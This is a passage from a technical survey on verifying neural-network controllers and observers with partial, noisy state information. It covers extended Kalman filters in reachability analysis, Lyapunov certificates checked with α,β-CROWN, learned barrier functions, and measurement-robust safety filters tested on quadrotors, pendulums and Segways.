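A linear observer doubles the number of state variables from n to 2n, so the unicycle benchmark would grow from four to eight. The network's input, the estimate x̂, is then part of the state, and the measurement noise enters the equation for x̂ as an ordinary disturbance. Existing tools such as CLIPPER and FABRIC could therefore verify a loop with an observer, even though their models don't include measurement noise.

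Earlier papers did this analysis for linear systems. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) computes the joint reachable set of the plant state and the controller's internal state, and chooses the controller that makes the final set small. *Co-design for Security and Performance* (2019) stacks the plant state, the estimate and the error into one vector to find the states an attacker could drive the plant to by forging sensor readings without raising an alarm.

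For a linear plant, a loop with a Kalman filter is no harder to verify than one with an observer. The filter's gains don't depend on the measurements, so the verifier can compute them all beforehand and use a different known matrix at each step. If the noise is Gaussian, the guarantee is probabilistic. *Correct-by-construction reach-avoid control of partially observable linear stochastic systems* (2021) uses the filter to turn such a plant into a finite model with thousands of states and millions of transitions, then plans routes on that model with a guaranteed probability of success. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) relates the probability that the true state leaves the safe set to the probability that the estimate does.

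The extended Kalman filter breaks this pattern. Because it linearises the plant at the current estimate, its gain depends on the estimates, so the verifier can't compute the gains beforehand and has to carry the covariance P as part of the state. P is symmetric and has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, so the joint state has

n + n + n(n + 1)/2

variables. That is 18 for a plant with four state variables and 102 for one with twelve, such as a quadrotor with position, attitude and their rates. A grid with 101 points per axis would need about 10³⁶ points for the smaller of the two. Methods without a grid avoid that number, but they have to bound the products and inverses in the covariance update at every step.

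### An extended Kalman filter in a reachability computation

Very few published reachability analyses include such a filter in the loop. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) may be the only one that carries the covariance through the computation. Paudel and Borquez remark that adding the estimator's mean and covariance to the state is "generally avoided" because it increases the state's dimension.

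Paudel and Borquez leave out the unmeasured part of the true state and work with the estimate and its covariance. Each measurement moves the estimate according to how far it differs from the predicted measurement. An adversary chooses this difference within κ standard deviations, as set by the estimator's own covariance. The failure set is also enlarged by κ standard deviations of the position error. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis then gives the backward reachable tube for the combined system of estimate and covariance, and a safety filter takes over the controls whenever the two come close to the tube.

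Only one of the three examples has a covariance that depends on the estimates, which is what makes extended filters computationally demanding. In the pursuit problem, the covariance depends on the evader's turning but not on the estimates, and in the quadrotor problem the filter is linear. The third example is a car that moves at constant speed and measures its position, but not its heading, using a radio beacon whose noise grows with distance. Its filter has nine dimensions, three for the estimates and six for the covariance entries.

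In 2,000 simulated runs per method, the car had to pass an obstacle while driving away from the beacon.

| Safety filter | Runs with a collision | Steps in which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | none |
| True-state tube, evaluated at the estimate | 61.3% | 19% |
| The same tube plus a margin for the largest uncertainty | 0% | 49% |
| Tube over estimate and covariance | 0% | 29% |

The large fixed margin was as safe here as carrying the covariance, but carrying the covariance led to fewer interventions because the safety filter did not have to intervene until the uncertainty had grown.

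The guarantee is weaker than it may appear from the table. With κ = 3, the true position is outside the failure set with probability at least 0.989 at any one instant, but this doesn't bound the probability of staying outside it for a whole run. In the pursuit problem, which has the same bound, up to 2.5% of runs ended in a collision. The theorem also assumes that the error is Gaussian with exactly the covariance the filter computes, which an extended Kalman filter does not ensure.

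Nine dimensions are too many for a grid, so Paudel and Borquez use a method called DeepReach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled points. In the pursuit problem, they compared the network with a grid solution on a slice where the dimension drops to four. The network marked between 4% and 8.5% of the unsafe set as safe, so the result isn't sound. The adversarial surprise is also conservative. On the grid, its tube covered 13.6 to 37 times the area of the true-state tube, though Paudel and Borquez had deliberately made the noise large.

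### Matrix inequalities for controllers with memory

A Lyapunov function on the joint state avoids following sets through time, and it doesn't require the controller to contain a recognisable estimator. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, use this for recurrent networks, which keep an internal memory ξ from one step to the next:

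ξ⁺ = A₁ξ + B₁w + B₂y

u = C₁ξ + D₁w + D₂y

w = φ(C₂ξ + D₃y)

Here φ applies an activation function such as tanh to each entry. Without w, this form includes an observer with linear feedback, where ξ is x̂, B₂ is the observer gain L and C₁ is −K. A trained controller can use its memory ξ for something other than a state estimate.

The proof replaces each activation with a sector bound, which confines its graph to the wedge between two lines through the origin with slopes α and β:

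(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0

For ReLU and tanh, the sector bounds have slopes 0 and 1. The Lyapunov function V = ζᵀPζ, with ζ = (x, ξ), is quadratic in the plant state and the memory together. It must shrink by a factor ρ² at every step, for every w that the sector bounds allow. As in the proof for Chen and colleagues' neural observer, adding the neurons' inequalities with nonnegative multipliers turns this requirement into a single linear matrix inequality. For a fixed controller, a solver can search for P and the multipliers efficiently.

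Suppose a network replaces −k·x̂ in the scalar plant, with a sector bound that keeps its output between −0.5x̂ and −1.9x̂. Then |x⁺| ≤ 0.7|x| + 1.9|e|, and without noise e⁺ = 0.5e, so V = x² + 20e² falls by at least a fifth at every step for any network in the sector, regardless of how many neurons it has. However, V gives a looser safety bound than the modular argument. With noise of up to 0.2 and a start from zero, the smallest level set of V that the loop provably never leaves allows |x| up to about 2.5, while the modular argument gives 1.773 for the same set of networks.

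Training a controller under this condition is harder than checking one, because P then multiplies the unknown weights and the problem is no longer convex. Gu and colleagues replace the condition with a stricter convex one, built around the P and multipliers from the previous round. Each round first changes the weights to increase the reward, using policy gradient, a standard reinforcement-learning method. It then moves them to the nearest weights that satisfy the inequality. Every controller that comes out of this second step has the guarantee

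|x(n)| ≤ √c · ρⁿ · |x(0)|

where c is the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. With c = 20, as in the scalar V, the bound allows the state to grow to 4.5 times its starting size before it decays.

The method also covers nonlinear and partly unknown plants, if the designer can write the plant as a linear part plus a remainder whose output stays within known limits relative to its input. Gu and colleagues compared it with ordinary policy gradient on six tasks: a linear and a nonlinear inverted pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-link arm called a pendubot, steering a car, and frequency control in a model of the New England power grid. They trained each controller three times. Trajectories converged in all six tasks with their method, but with ordinary policy gradient they diverged from some starting points in every task except steering, where the plant is stable without control.

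None of these certificates covers sensor noise, because the measurement in the plant model is exactly y = Cx. Because V shrinks by a fixed factor, bounded noise would leave the state in some neighbourhood of the target, but a safety proof needs the size of that neighbourhood, and the bound on it can be loose, as the scalar example shows. The second training step also scales poorly. The number of variables in its optimization problem grows with the square of the network's size, and solution time usually grows with the cube of that number, so doubling the network's size makes the step take about 64 times as long.

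Chen and colleagues have a similar certificate for a linear plant with two networks in the loop, one providing the observer's correction and the other acting as the controller on x̂. The certificate for Wang and colleagues' larger observers covers only the estimation error, not the plant. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) searches for a Lyapunov function that covers both a general nonlinear plant and a neural observer.

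### Replacing the controller and the filter with one network

A predictive controller with an extended Kalman filter is about the hardest to verify, because the loop then contains an optimisation problem at every step as well as the filter's covariance equations. Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, train one recurrent network to replace both the controller and the filter. The network takes the measurement and the target as inputs, updates a memory z and outputs a command.

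The training data are recorded runs of the original controller and filter. The main loss penalises differences between the network's commands and the original ones. A second term penalises the network wherever a quadratic function V of the plant state and z fails to decrease as required over two steps:

τV(n + 2) + V(n + 1) − (1 + τ)V(n) ≤ −S(n)

S, another quadratic function, and τ ≥ 0 are both learned. A positive τ lets V rise at one step if it falls enough over the next. This term uses the Kalman filter's estimates because the true states would be unavailable on a real plant. A third term makes the network hold the correct command once the plant is at its target.

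Xie and colleagues tried this on a simulated chemical reactor with two states, temperature and concentration. The sensor measures only the concentration, with noise of at most 0.04 kmol/m³, and the controller sets the temperature of a cooling jacket. Training used 100 runs of 80 steps and took 32 minutes. The trained network needed 0.057 milliseconds per command, compared with 193 milliseconds for the original pair. It brought the reactor close to its target from all 100 new starting states.

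The penalty on V also helped when the original controller was poor. Xie and colleagues cut that controller's planning horizon from ten steps to one and tested 2,000 starting states. The original controller and a network trained only to imitate it both succeeded from 1,208 of them. The network trained with the extra terms succeeded from those and 101 more.

Some of the guarantees hold by construction, because the network clips its command to the jacket's limits and a tanh keeps its memory between −1 and 1. The paper also proves that the loop is input-to-state practically stable if the two-step inequality, with an allowance for noise, holds along every trajectory and some regularity conditions are met. This is the input-to-state property from the second section with a fixed constant added to the bound.

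The evidence that the inequality holds along every trajectory is statistical here. Xie and colleagues simulated 150,000 runs with random starts and noise, and found no violation of the inequality or of the state limits. If either kind of violation had a probability above 1 in 10,000 per run, the chance of seeing none in that many runs would be less than one in a million. The guarantees of stability and constraint satisfaction are therefore probabilistic, and they apply to new runs drawn from the same distribution on the same simulated reactor. The state limits were an easy test, since no run came within 2.5 units of one.

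A deterministic proof may be feasible for this loop. The two networks that update the memory and compute the command each have only three small hidden layers, so a bound-propagation tool could in principle handle them together with the reactor model. Xie and colleagues leave stronger safety and invariance certificates to future work.

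## Can a controller, an observer and a stability proof be learned together?

Xie and colleagues tested their trained loop on 150,000 simulated runs, which leaves a small chance that it fails somewhere. A verifier can remove that chance if the loop is small enough. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues trained a controller, an observer and a Lyapunov function together, then used bound propagation to prove that the whole loop converges. They present this as the first such guarantee for general nonlinear plants. Their method bounds the actual network, whereas the matrix inequalities of the previous section replace every neuron with a sector bound.

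### The observer, the controller and the Lyapunov function

The observer copies the plant model and corrects it with a neural network φ:

x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0)

When φ(x̂, s) = Ls, this is the Luenberger observer. A trained φ can also vary the correction with the estimate, as an extended Kalman filter does, but it has no covariance that the stability proof would have to include.

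The last term keeps a correct estimate correct when the sensor has no noise, whatever weights training produces. If x̂ = x, then y − h(x̂) = 0, so the two network terms cancel and x̂⁺ = f(x, u) = x⁺.

The controller u = π(x̂, y) takes both the state estimate and the raw measurement as inputs. The estimate would be enough for a linear plant, but in a nonlinear plant two different true states can have the same estimate, and y helps distinguish them. A constant offset makes the network's output at the target equal to the command that holds the plant there, and a clamp keeps every command within the actuator's limits.

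The joint state is (x, e), and its error part follows

e⁺ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, h(x) − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0) − f(x, u)

(The paper prints the last term as the current state x. That looks like a slip, because a zero error would then not stay zero.)

The Lyapunov function for both output-feedback systems is quadratic:

V(x, e) = ζᵀ(εI + RᵀR)ζ

where ζ stacks x − x* and e, x* is the target, ε is a small positive number and training chooses the matrix R. Since RᵀR can't make V negative, V is positive everywhere except at the target, whatever R is. R can also link x with e, so the proof can use how the two vary together.

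### A condition that a verifier can check over a box

The proof requires V to decrease inside a level set {V < ρ}, but α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Yang and colleagues use, works on boxes. Earlier methods therefore required V to decrease everywhere in a box, then took the largest level set that fits inside it. This requirement is too strict, because trajectories that start near the corners of the box may never converge.

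Yang and colleagues check a weaker condition. For every (x, e) in the box,

either V⁺ ≤ (1 − κ)V and (x⁺, e⁺) is in the box, or V ≥ ρ

where V⁺ is the value of V after one step and κ is a fixed rate between 0 and 1. The certified set S contains the points of the box with V < ρ. For a point in S the second alternative is false, so the first must hold. V therefore falls and stays below ρ, and the next point is still in the box, so it is in S too. The same argument applies at the next step, and the one after. S is invariant, and V shrinks geometrically to zero along every trajectory in it. Because S lies inside the box, this is also a safety proof: no state variable ever leaves its range.

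Under the new condition, the certified set may touch the walls of the box and be cut off by them. The paper's example is the plant x⁺ = x + 0.1u in two dimensions, with u = −x, V = |x|² and a box from −1 to 1 on each axis. The older method certifies only the unit disc, with an area of 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole square, with an area of 4. The difference grows quickly with dimension, and in eight dimensions the unit ball fills only 1.6% of the box around it.

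### Training by gradient search, then proof

Training looks for points that break the condition. It measures the violation at a point by

min(max(V⁺ − (1 − κ)V, 0) + c₀H, ρ − V)

where H is how far the next point lies outside the box and c₀ is a weight. The result is positive only if the point is inside the level set and either V fails to fall fast enough or the next point leaves the box.

In each round, the algorithm searches the surface of the box for the smallest value of V and sets ρ somewhat above it. It then runs gradient ascent on the violation from random points in the box, adds the points it reaches to the training set, and adjusts R and the weights of all the networks. Earlier methods called an exact solver in every round to find counterexamples. Gradient search takes much less computation and was good enough to guide training.

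The loss has three more terms. The first penalises V if its level set leaves out chosen states, since otherwise a tiny region would satisfy every condition. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the networks' slopes low and the verifier's bounds tight. The third penalises the observer's error in predicting the next state, and training easily diverges without it.

α,β-CROWN checks the trained networks, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. It splits the box into pieces until it can prove that one of the two alternatives holds throughout each piece. The algorithm finds the largest ρ that passes by bisection, starting from one value that passes and one that fails.

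The code published with *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* excludes a very small region around the target from verification, 0.1% by default, because V is so close to zero there that the verifier may run into numerical problems. The computation therefore shows only that trajectories reach this region. Proving that they converge inside it would require a separate local argument.

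### The pendulum and the quadrotor

The pendulum has to balance upright while the sensor reports only its angle. The motor's torque is at most a third of mgl, the largest torque that gravity can exert on the pendulum, so the motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 19° of upright. Earlier certified controllers, which read the full state, could use torques of up to 8.15 times mgl.

The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and has to cruise 1 m above the ground. Its only sensor is a lidar that measures distance along six rays, up to 5 m. Calculating each distance involves dividing by a cosine and applying a cut-off, which rules out methods that need polynomials. The new condition was essential here, because gradient search could always find a counterexample when Yang and colleagues required V to decrease throughout the whole box.

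| Task | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state | 2 | 33 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s |
| Quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours |

These times don't isolate the effect of adding an observer. The full-state quadrotor has six state variables. The lidar version drops the horizontal position and speed, leaving four state variables, and the observer adds four estimation errors, for eight variables in total. Adding an observer to the original task would have resulted in twelve. The lidar version's box is also much smaller, with height deviations of up to 0.1 m instead of 0.75 m. The two pendulum tasks also differ in the box, the torque limit and the form of V.

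### Training on boxes instead of points

Networks that pass a gradient search can still be slow to verify, because training on points doesn't directly tighten the verifier's bounds. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on the bounds instead. They divide the large box into small ones and use these as the training set. For each small box, bound propagation gives an upper limit on the violation anywhere inside it. This limit is differentiable, so gradient descent can push it below zero.

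After each pass through the data, the algorithm splits every failing box along the dimension that lowers the loss most, so the hardest regions end up with the smallest boxes. For the lidar quadrotor, the training set grew from 44,032 boxes to 20.4 million, of which 94% passed without further splitting. α,β-CROWN had to examine 2.7 billion smaller pieces to check the rest.

| | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
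|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, volume of certified region | 6.26 | 12.23 |
| Pendulum, training | 7.3 min | 11.8 min |
| Pendulum, verification | 94 s | 5.3 s |
| Quadrotor, volume of certified region | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Quadrotor, training | 7.5 min | 2.0 hours |
| Quadrotor, verification | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours |

The total time fell from 9 hours to 2.8 hours for the quadrotor but rose by about three minutes for the pendulum. The short verification times depend on starting the verifier from the boxes from training. When it started from the undivided box, it still had not finished the quadrotor proof after 12 hours.

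Shi and colleagues' certified region for the quadrotor has 164 times the volume of Yang and colleagues', which in eight dimensions is equivalent to a factor of 1.9 in each direction. The whole box has a volume of about 0.001. If the certified regions were ellipsoids with the proportions of the box, they would allow height deviations of about 3.8 cm for Yang and colleagues and 7.2 cm for Shi and colleagues, with errors in the height estimate of up to half that.

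The comparison has two discrepancies. The pendulum box that Yang and colleagues list has a volume of only 2.5, so the figure of 6.26 must belong to a model trained on a larger box. Shi and colleagues describe the lidar with four rays instead of six.

### What sensor noise would change

Neither of these proofs covers sensor noise. Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both allow uncertainty only in the starting state and the starting error, and assume the measurement is exactly y = h(x) at every step. The certificates therefore show that the loop works when some state variables are unmeasured, but not that it tolerates measurement errors.

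With noise, the measurement is h(x) + ν, and a correct estimate no longer stays correct. Its next error is φ(x̂, ν) − φ(x̂, 0). As with any error that doesn't vanish, the condition V⁺ ≤ (1 − κ)V then fails near the target. A weaker condition can still hold:

V⁺ ≤ (1 − κ)V + c

where c is the most that bounded noise can add in one step. Applying it n times to a starting value V₀ gives

V ≤ (1 − κ)ⁿV₀ + c/κ

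The loop now converges to the neighbourhood {V ≤ c/κ} instead of a point. The level set {V < ρ} stays invariant only if c/κ ≤ ρ, so too much noise leaves no certified region.

The scalar loop from the earlier sections shows the sizes involved. Take k = 1.9, the observer gain 0.7, noise of at most 0.2, and

V = x² + 1.8xe + 5.7e²

Without noise, V falls by at least 28% at every step. With noise, V⁺ ≤ 0.72V + 3.7ν², so c = 0.148 and the loop settles where V ≤ 0.53. In that region |x| is at most 0.79, so the plant stays within the limit of 1. The 0.79 bound lies between the exact worst case of 0.591 and the modular route's 1.773. Without the term 1.8xe, no choice of the other coefficient brings the bound below 2.4.

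*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives a theorem of this form for bounded disturbances, and states it as a condition that α,β-CROWN can check. The disturbance can enter the dynamics in any way, so the theorem also covers sensor noise in the joint dynamics of (x, e). One practical obstacle is the size of the verification problem, since noise on six lidar rays would raise the number of variables the verifier has to split from eight to fourteen. The certified quadrotor regions are also so small that a lidar error of a centimetre or two might leave no level set with c/κ ≤ ρ.

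The controller's direct use of y might make the loop more sensitive to sensor noise. In the scalar loop, the aggressive controller was safe only when it acted on the observer's estimate. Training without noise does not penalize a network for using y directly.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, come close to what a noise proof would need. They train a recurrent controller for a pendulum under a bounded torque disturbance and use α,β-CROWN to verify the plant and the controller's memory together, but the controller measures the full plant state without noise. Their results also show how conservative matrix inequalities can be. For the same controller and Lyapunov-like function, a matrix inequality certified an area of 0.16 in the plane of angle and speed, while α,β-CROWN certified 8.2. Joint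 training raised the α,β-CROWN figure to 12.5. However, the matrix inequality took two seconds, and the last α,β-CROWN proof took 26 minutes.

Three other successors have gone back to state feedback, where the controller reads the true state. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports certified regions between 5 and 150,000 times as large as those of earlier methods. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) adds bounded disturbances to the plant, and *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds the positivity of V into the network.

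### Learning a barrier function with the observer

When the goal is only to avoid unsafe states, a barrier function can replace the Lyapunov function. Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, warn that an observer and a controller designed separately may be unsafe even without disturbances. Their remedy relies on known properties of the estimation error, such as a bound, and the next section covers barrier conditions with a margin for that error. Jagabathula, Basu and Jagtap (2025), in *Neural Network-based Co-design of Output-Feedback Control Barrier Function and Observer*, avoid the error bound by training three networks together: an observer, a controller u = π(x̂) and a barrier function b(x, x̂) of both the true state and the estimate. The barrier function has to satisfy three conditions:

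- b ≥ 0 whenever x and x̂ are both in the starting set.
- b < 0 whenever x is unsafe or x̂ is outside its allowed region.
- ḃ ≥ −0.1b everywhere, where ḃ is the rate of change of b as the plant and the observer move together.

If the plant and the observer both start in the starting set, these conditions keep b nonnegative, so x never becomes unsafe. The estimate may stay wrong for the whole run, as long as the pair (x, x̂) remains where b ≥ 0.

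Training checks these conditions only at sample points, and a Lipschitz constant extends the result to the points in between. Write each condition as q(x, x̂) ≤ 0. Suppose every point of the joint space lies within a distance r of some sample, and training has pushed q down to η or less at every sample, where η is negative. If q changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, then between the samples it is at most η + Λr. The conditions therefore hold everywhere if

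Λr + η ≤ 0

The training loop recomputes the networks' Lipschitz constants and includes this inequality in the loss. If training succeeds, no separate verification is needed.

| | DC motor | Pendulum | Three water tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured | current | speed | third level |
| η | −0.0532 | −0.0538 | −0.0529 |
| Λ | 2.312 | 2.776 | 0.55 |
| r | 0.023 | 0.0193 | 0.0957 |
| Λr + η | −0.000024 | −0.00022 | −0.00027 |

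In simulation, all three systems stayed safe. The trained controller kept the motor safe even with an inaccurate observer, while Agrawal and Panagou's controller kept it safe only if the estimate converged to the true state.

The formal guarantees are less secure than the simulations suggest. For the motor, the paper prints a margin of −0.00024, but the value computed from its own numbers is −0.000024. Jagabathula and colleagues also accept a training loss of up to about 0.0001 instead of zero, which is larger in magnitude than the recomputed margin. In the tank model, the flow between two tanks depends on the square root of the difference in their levels. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so no finite Λ covers states in which two levels are equal, and the theorem does not apply to this example as it stands.

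The method also needs many samples. A regular grid fine enough for the motor has about 256,000 points in its four joint dimensions. The tanks have six joint dimensions, and the same r would require about 3 billion points. The larger r in the table reduces that to about 530,000, but this r works only because Λ is so small. Training took about 2.5 hours with two state variables and 5.5 hours with three. Branch-and-bound handles uneven problems better because it splits only where the bounds are loose, whereas a single Lipschitz constant requires the densest sampling everywhere.

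These systems have no sensor noise either. Noise would not break the form of this proof as it does with a Lyapunov function, since b only has to stay nonnegative and doesn't have to keep falling. If b changes by at most G per unit change in x̂, and the observer's output by at most Λₒ per unit change in the measurement, then noise of up to μ lowers ḃ by at most GΛₒμ. The test becomes

Λr + η + GΛₒμ ≤ 0

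For the trained motor controller, GΛₒμ would have to stay below 0.000024, which allows almost no noise. Designers would have to retrain with a lower η or a finer grid.

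## How do safety filters work when the state is known only to within a set?

If a learned controller fails verification, the designer can add a safety filter instead of retraining the controller. The filter corrects the controller's commands while the machine runs, but it can evaluate the barrier function b only at an estimate of the state.

In the scalar loop, the safe set |x| ≤ 1 has two edges and needs a barrier function for each, 1 − x and 1 + x. With α(r) = 0.1r, the discrete-time condition from the first section gives, for the upper edge,

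1 − (1.2x + u) ≥ 0.9(1 − x), or u ≤ 0.1 − 0.3x

Suppose the plant is at x = 1 but the estimate is 0.8. The condition, evaluated at the estimate, permits any command up to −0.14. A command of −0.14 takes the plant to 1.2 − 0.14 = 1.06, which is outside the safe set.

The remedy is to require the safety condition to hold at every state the plant might be in. If the estimation error is at most E = 0.2, the worst possible state for the upper edge is x̂ + 0.2, and the condition becomes u ≤ 0.04 − 0.3x̂. At x̂ = 0.8, the largest permitted command is then −0.2, which holds the plant at 1. The lower edge likewise requires u ≥ −0.04 − 0.3x̂, so the filter must choose u within 0.04 of −0.3x̂.

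If the error bound is E, the band of commands that satisfy both conditions has half-width 0.1 − 0.3E, so it is empty once E exceeds 1/3. With α(r) = r, which lets the plant reach the edge of the safe set in one step, the half-width is 1 − 1.2E, and the band is empty only once E exceeds about 0.83.

### What a filter's guarantee covers

A filter changes the controller, so its guarantee does not apply to the original one. With α(r) = r and E = 0.2, the filter changes the commands of both scalar controllers only when |x̂| exceeds 1.09. For k = 1.9, these rare corrections are enough to ensure that the loop always stays in the safe set, which the same controller can leave at the fifth step without a filter. For example, if the plant is at 1 and the estimate is 1.2, the controller commands −2.28, which would send the plant to −1.08. The filter changes the command to −2.2, and the plant moves to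 −1.

The proof doesn't use the value of k, so it would also hold for a controller that issued random commands. The filter's interventions don't show that a controller is unsafe. With α(r) = 0.1r, the filter also overrides the gentle controller (k = 0.5), which tolerates errors of up to 0.6 without the filter. At x̂ = 0.8, the filter changes that controller's command from −0.4 to −0.28.

### A margin built from Lipschitz constants

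For a nonlinear plant, checking every possible state at every step is harder. Most of the work on this problem uses continuous-time plants of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where the command enters linearly. The ordinary barrier condition ḃ ≥ −α(b) then becomes

F(x) + G(x)u ≥ 0, where F(x) = ∇b(x)·f(x) + α(b(x)) and G(x) = ∇b(x)·g(x)

F is the room to spare when the command is zero, and G is how strongly each unit of command raises b.

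Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replaced the check over all possible states with a single inequality at the estimate. Let Λ_F and Λ_G be Lipschitz constants of F and G. If the true state is within E of the estimate, F can differ between the two by at most Λ_F·E and G by at most Λ_G·E, so

F(x) + G(x)u ≥ F(x̂) + G(x̂)u − E(Λ_F + Λ_G|u|)

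The filter keeps the right side nonnegative, so the left side is nonnegative at the true state. The margin has a fixed part, EΛ_F, and a part that grows with the command, EΛ_G|u|, because an error in the state estimate also causes an error in the predicted effect of each unit of command. In the scalar loop, a command has the same effect in every state, so only the fixed part remains. With α(r) = 0.1r, EΛ_F is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is the amount by which the upper limit on u fell.

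The inequality also shows when no admissible command exists. Each unit of command in the best direction raises the right side by |G(x̂)| and lowers it by EΛ_G. If the gain is larger than the cost, a strong enough command will satisfy the condition, provided the actuator can deliver it. Otherwise every command makes matters worse. The best choice is then u = 0, and it works only if F(x̂) is at least EΛ_F. A solution therefore exists at every estimate as long as

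E < max{ |G(x̂)|/Λ_G , F(x̂)/Λ_F }

Dean and colleagues use this limit to plan where to collect training data, since a vision network needs more examples near states where the tolerable error is small. They also note that engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the solver violate the condition at a penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but the command may not be safe.

Dean and colleagues' condition uses only the size of the error, whereas Agrawal and Panagou's filters rely on the properties of a particular kind of observer. But Dean and colleagues assume that one noise-free measurement, such as a camera image, determines the whole state, and they leave Kalman filters to future work.

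### The Segway experiments

Dean and colleagues tested the margin on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) then tested it on a real Segway. The Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a line 2 m from its origin and estimated its position with an onboard camera.

| Test | Error | Ordinary filter | Filter with margin |
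|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, constant pitch offset | 0.2 | left the safe set | stayed inside |
| Simulated, pitch estimated from images | up to about 0.2 | left the safe set | stayed inside |
| Simulated, constant position offset | 0.4 m | left after 3 s | stayed inside |
| Real Segway, camera position | assumed at most 0.4 m | left after 6.7 s | stayed inside |

In the hardware run with the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed inside the safe set while the true position left it. The filter satisfied its condition, but the position estimate it used was wrong.

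These tests are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the guarantee. Both papers estimated at least some of their Lipschitz constants from sampled slopes, which can underestimate the true constants but never overestimate them. In the simulation with images, the filter allowed for an error of 0.2 and the largest error was 0.201, so the theorem's assumption failed slightly even though the Segway stayed safe. On the real Segway, Cosner and colleagues chose the bound of 0.4 m from motion-capture recordings, so its validity depends on those recordings.

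### Robust barrier functions and the enlarged set

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, avoid the problem of missing commands by treating the estimation error as an error in the command. Let k be the filtered controller. The plant receives k(x̂) instead of k(x), and the difference between them has some size, at most D. Their filter enforces

F(x) + G(x)u ≥ a₁|G(x)| + a₂|G(x)|²

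where the designer chooses the positive gains a₁ and a₂. Replacing k(x) with k(x̂) lowers the left side by at most D|G(x)|, so the real plant satisfies

ḃ + α(b) ≥ (a₁ − D)|G(x)| + a₂|G(x)|²

If D is at most a₁, the right side is never negative and the original safe set stays invariant. If D is larger, the right side can fall as low as −(D − a₁)²/(4a₂). The filter then protects only the larger set where

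α(b(x)) ≥ −(D − a₁)²/(4a₂)

For example, let b = 1 − x², α(b) = b and a₁ = a₂ = 1. With D = 0.8, the plant stays in |x| ≤ 1. With D = 2, the guarantee is only that b ≥ −0.25, or |x| ≤ 1.12, which doesn't rule out hitting a wall at x = 1.

The advantage of this condition is that any ordinary barrier function also works here, provided commands have no limits. Where G is zero, both added terms vanish and the condition is the ordinary one. Where G is nonzero, a strong enough command satisfies it. The filter can also be designed without an error bound, although an engineer needs one to find out which set it protects.

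The engineer also needs to know how steep the filtered controller is, because D grows with its slope. Larger gains can make the controller steeper, so beyond some point increasing them reduces the error the controller tolerates. Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend starting with small gains and raising them gradually.

In a simulation of a wheeled robot in a corridor, an error always made the robot appear closer to the middle than it was. The ordinary filter let the robot cross the corridor's edge at an error of only 0.1. With both gains at 2 and the same error, the robot stayed so close to the middle that it no longer followed its reference path.

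*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) reduces this caution by choosing new gains at every step. Its filter samples 100 states near the estimate, computes the command at each, and uses the largest change in the command as its value for D. The filter then searches a grid of gains for the pair that enlarges the protected set the least. Away from obstacles, the gains drop nearly to zero.

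In the paper's hardware test, a tracked robot had to pass two obstacles on a raised platform. The "deviation time" is how long each filter kept the robot off its reference path.

| Filter | Outcome | Deviation time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | stuck at the first obstacle | 34.2 |
| New barrier function, both gains zero | fell off the platform | 26.0 |
| Fixed gains | safe but cautious | 35.8 |
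| Gains that depend only on b | left the safe set | 26.3 |
| Gains adapted to the current error | safe | 16.6 |

The ordinary filter got stuck because its barrier function doesn't account for steering. The other four use a barrier function that includes the heading. The filter whose gains depend only on b was safe in simulation, where the error bound was constant. On the real robot, the error varied over time, and those gains didn't adjust to it.

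The formal guarantee does not cover the successful run, because a sample of 100 states can miss the largest change in the command and because the error bound was only a 95% confidence interval from the robot's extended Kalman filter. The true error would sometimes exceed that bound even if the filter's covariance were right. Daş and colleagues also mention a method that learns its margin while the robot runs, but it corrects for an inaccurate plant model and assumes accurate measurements.

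### Optimising over the whole uncertainty set

Sometimes a command exists that is safe for every possible state, but a margin based on Lipschitz constants hides it. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, give an example with the plant

ẋ = x(x² − 1.1025) + (1 − x²)u

and b = 1 − x², α(b) = b. The estimate is 1 and the true state is somewhere between 0.95 and 1.05. At the estimate, G is zero, so the measurement-robust condition gives no credit for any command. F is 0.205 there, less than the fixed margin of about 0.28, so the filter finds no solution.

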